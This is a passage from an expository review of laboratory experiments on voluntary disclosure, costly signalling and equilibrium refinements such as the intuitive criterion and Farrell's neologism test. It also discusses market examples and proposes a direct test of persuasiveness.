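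An A should be much weaker evidence of a red urn if the sender picked it from 50 balls than if it was the only ball. If it was the only ball, the chance that the urn is red is 45/55, or 82 per cent, and receivers guessed 82 on average. But a yellow urn also yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 per cent of the time, so if every sender showed their best ball, an A would leave the chance of a red urn barely above 50 per cent. Receivers guessed 64. They understood that the sender had picked the ball, but didn't allow for it enough.

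Farina and colleagues found that receivers made about equally large errors after selected evidence and after silence. Selection misled receivers more overall because it happened in nearly every round when there were many balls.

Some senders also passed up the chance to mislead. When senders could show three of 50 balls, 17 per cent showed their best balls from a red urn but often their worst from a yellow one. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. They earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. Their honesty made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. It could not have shown up in most of the older disclosure experiments, because the theory already predicted full disclosure there.

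Deception-averse senders also complicate the case for mandatory disclosure, because some withhold a favourable ball when showing it would mislead the receiver. In a simulation of the game with one ball, requiring senders to show the ball raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess from 0.32 to at most 0.34.

### Silence in markets

Voluntary disclosure in markets is also incomplete. Jin and colleagues cite Mathios (2000), who studied salad dressings, and Luca and Smith (2015), who studied business school rankings. Many food producers left nutritional information off their products until the law required it, and many schools advertised only the rankings in which they did well. But it is hard to tell from such cases whether buyers are too trusting, because disclosure may be costly or buyers may already know enough about the product.

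Films give a more direct test. Distributors sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens, and Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that they tend to do this with weaker films. Jin and colleagues say the data suggest that audiences don't fully infer the lower quality. If so, distributors are right to stay silent, like the senders with a 2.

The feedback results suggest that markets should come closer to full disclosure when buyers soon discover the quality of what they bought and buy it often, as with the crunchiness of a cereal. Buyers may never find out how much fat is in a salad dressing or how clean a restaurant's kitchen is, and they buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from their mistakes.

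### Costly signals and the order in which people learn

Banks, Camerer and Porter built six signalling games, each with two pooling equilibria, for *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990), a working paper that became a 1994 article. In each game, a different test accepts one equilibrium and rejects the other. They ran 13 sessions with six people each, drawn from three universities and the staff of a NASA laboratory. Subjects usually played a game for ten periods with random partners. The table shows how often a pair's choices fitted each equilibrium in periods 6 to 10.

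| Test that separates the equilibria | Accepted equilibrium | Rejected equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity (close to D1) | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response (stricter than D1) | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

In the game designed to test the intuitive criterion, subjects played 20 periods, and every pair in the last ten matched the equilibrium that the criterion accepts. This doesn't show that people reason as the criterion assumes. In the divinity game, both equilibria pass the intuitive criterion, but only 53 per cent of play matched either one. Banks and colleagues conclude that no test predicts well in every game.

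Senders caused most of the departures from equilibrium. They tended to choose the message of whichever equilibrium gave their own type a higher payoff, even though both equilibria required the types to pool. In the second game in the table, the two equilibria give the types the same payoffs as the beer and quiche equilibria do. Of the senders who preferred the intuitive equilibrium, 90 per cent chose its message, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

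This early separation can determine which equilibrium people reach. Lai and Lim report that a 1992 experiment by Brandts and Holt supported the intuitive criterion. In their 1993 follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt changed the payoffs but not the set of equilibria. Play then adjusted along a different path and sometimes ended in the equilibrium that the criterion rejects.

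One can produce the same effect in the beer-quiche game by changing only what senders get if there is a duel:

| Sender's payoff | Beer, duel | Beer, no duel | Quiche, duel | Quiche, no duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wimp | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Both pooling equilibria still exist, and the intuitive criterion still rejects the one with quiche. If inexperienced senders think either breakfast has a 50% chance of leading to a duel, surly senders expect 1.75 from quiche and 1.5 from beer, so they order quiche. Wimps expect the reverse and order beer. Receivers learn to duel with beer drinkers and leave quiche eaters alone, so the wimps switch to quiche. Surly senders keep ordering quiche because they believe beer leads to a duel, so everyone ends up with quiche.

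With the original payoffs, surly senders would have started with beer and the wimps would have copied them. So the intuitive criterion can fail even when everyone learns sensibly. It rules out the belief that a beer drinker is probably a wimp, but in this example the beer drinkers that receivers have met were wimps. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* tests a learning rule based on Brandts and Holt's idea, and finds that the rule predicts which way people switch but not how fast.

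The size of the gain from deviating seems to matter too. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms know more than investors about their own prospects and can burn money as a signal. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when everyone preferred another equilibrium. The outcome depended instead on how much a valuable firm could earn by deviating and successfully signalling its value, whereas persuasiveness does not depend on the size of this gain.

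### A new sentence

Lai and Lim tested whether a new message can break up an equilibrium in which senders tell the truth, when messages do not directly affect payoffs. Their experiment used 292 students in Hong Kong. Each sender had one of two types and could either state it truthfully or lie. In some versions, senders could also say "I won't tell you". Groups played 20 rounds.

In the first game, as in Farrell's "I Won't Tell You", both types get 20 if the receiver identifies them and 30 if the receiver keeps the prior. The new sentence is therefore self-signalling. In the second game, type 1 gets 50 if the receiver keeps the prior, but type 2 gets only 10, so type 2 has no reason to say the new sentence. In the first game, adding the sentence cut the share of rounds in which the sender told the truth and the receiver acted on it from 66 to 21 per cent. In the second, the share fell from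 55 to 39 per cent, which is not a statistically significant change. Farrell's test predicts this difference between the games.

Receivers also changed how they read the old sentences. In the first game, they acted on "I am type 1" 71 per cent of the time when there were two sentences and 54 per cent when there were three. In the second game, this share rose from 62 to 80 per cent. Judging by senders' choices, the claim's accuracy fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in the first game and rose slightly in the second. Receivers' trust therefore moved in the right direction, but it fell too far in the first game, because the payoffs make the claim worth acting on whenever it is true at least two times in three.

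This overreaction helps explain why the new sentence didn't help the senders. The sentence disrupted the truthful equilibrium, but players did not settle into babbling instead. Senders averaged 19.5 in the first game with three sentences, about the same as with two and far below the 30 they would get if receivers kept the prior.

The evidence is weaker when the players have no common language. In other sessions, senders had two meaningless symbols for 20 rounds and then received a third. In the first game, six of 12 groups had given the original symbols distinct meanings, and in three of those the new symbol came to mean that the sender could be either type. In the second game, nine groups had given the original symbols distinct meanings, and the new symbol came to mean "either type" in one of them. Average rates of successful communication barely changed in either game.

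Farrell's test cannot help choose between equilibria when they all fail it. De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal therefore grade equilibria by how many senders have a credible deviation and how much they would gain. In Crawford and Sobel's model with a bias of 0.1, for example, both equilibria fail. Under babbling, the credible claim "my type is above 0.53" would attract 47 per cent of types and reduce their loss by 0.12 on average. In the two-message equilibrium, the claim "my type is above 0.63" would attract 37 per cent and reduce their loss by 0.06. The two-message equilibrium is therefore more stable by this rough measure.

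Lai and Lim report that the graded measure fits the results of several earlier experiments. In de Groot Ruiz and colleagues' own experiment, Farrell's test predicted well when it selected a single equilibrium, and the graded measure did best when Farrell's test did not.

### The step nobody has isolated

None of these experiments appears to test persuasiveness directly. The disclosure experiments come closest because they cover every step of an unraveling, although their senders could prove what they disclosed. Senders with a 2 would prefer everyone to stay silent, but they disclosed more often as receivers grew more sceptical of silence. Lai and Lim tested whether a new reading attracts the types who gain from it and whether receivers then reinterpret the old messages, but neither of their games has a reluctant type that should eventually follow the others. The costly signalling experiments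 mostly compare where play ends up.

A direct test would need at least three types and a message that proves nothing. The job market with abilities 1, 2 and 3 would meet both requirements, but if the shares of workers at those abilities are 35, 20 and 45 per cent, a high worker gains only 0.03 by leaving the pool, which subjects might not notice. With shares of 45, 10 and 45 per cent, the gain is 0.21. The pool then pays 2, while middle and high workers who share an education level of 1.82 get 1.91 and 2.21 respectively. A middle worker would therefore rather stay in the pool until the high workers leave, when the wage without education should fall to 1.18.

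If firms kept paying 2 after the high workers had left, the unraveling would fail because receivers trusted the old message too much. If the wage fell and the middle workers still stayed, it would fail because the senders didn't respond. Running the market with and without feedback would show whether either mistake disappears with experience.
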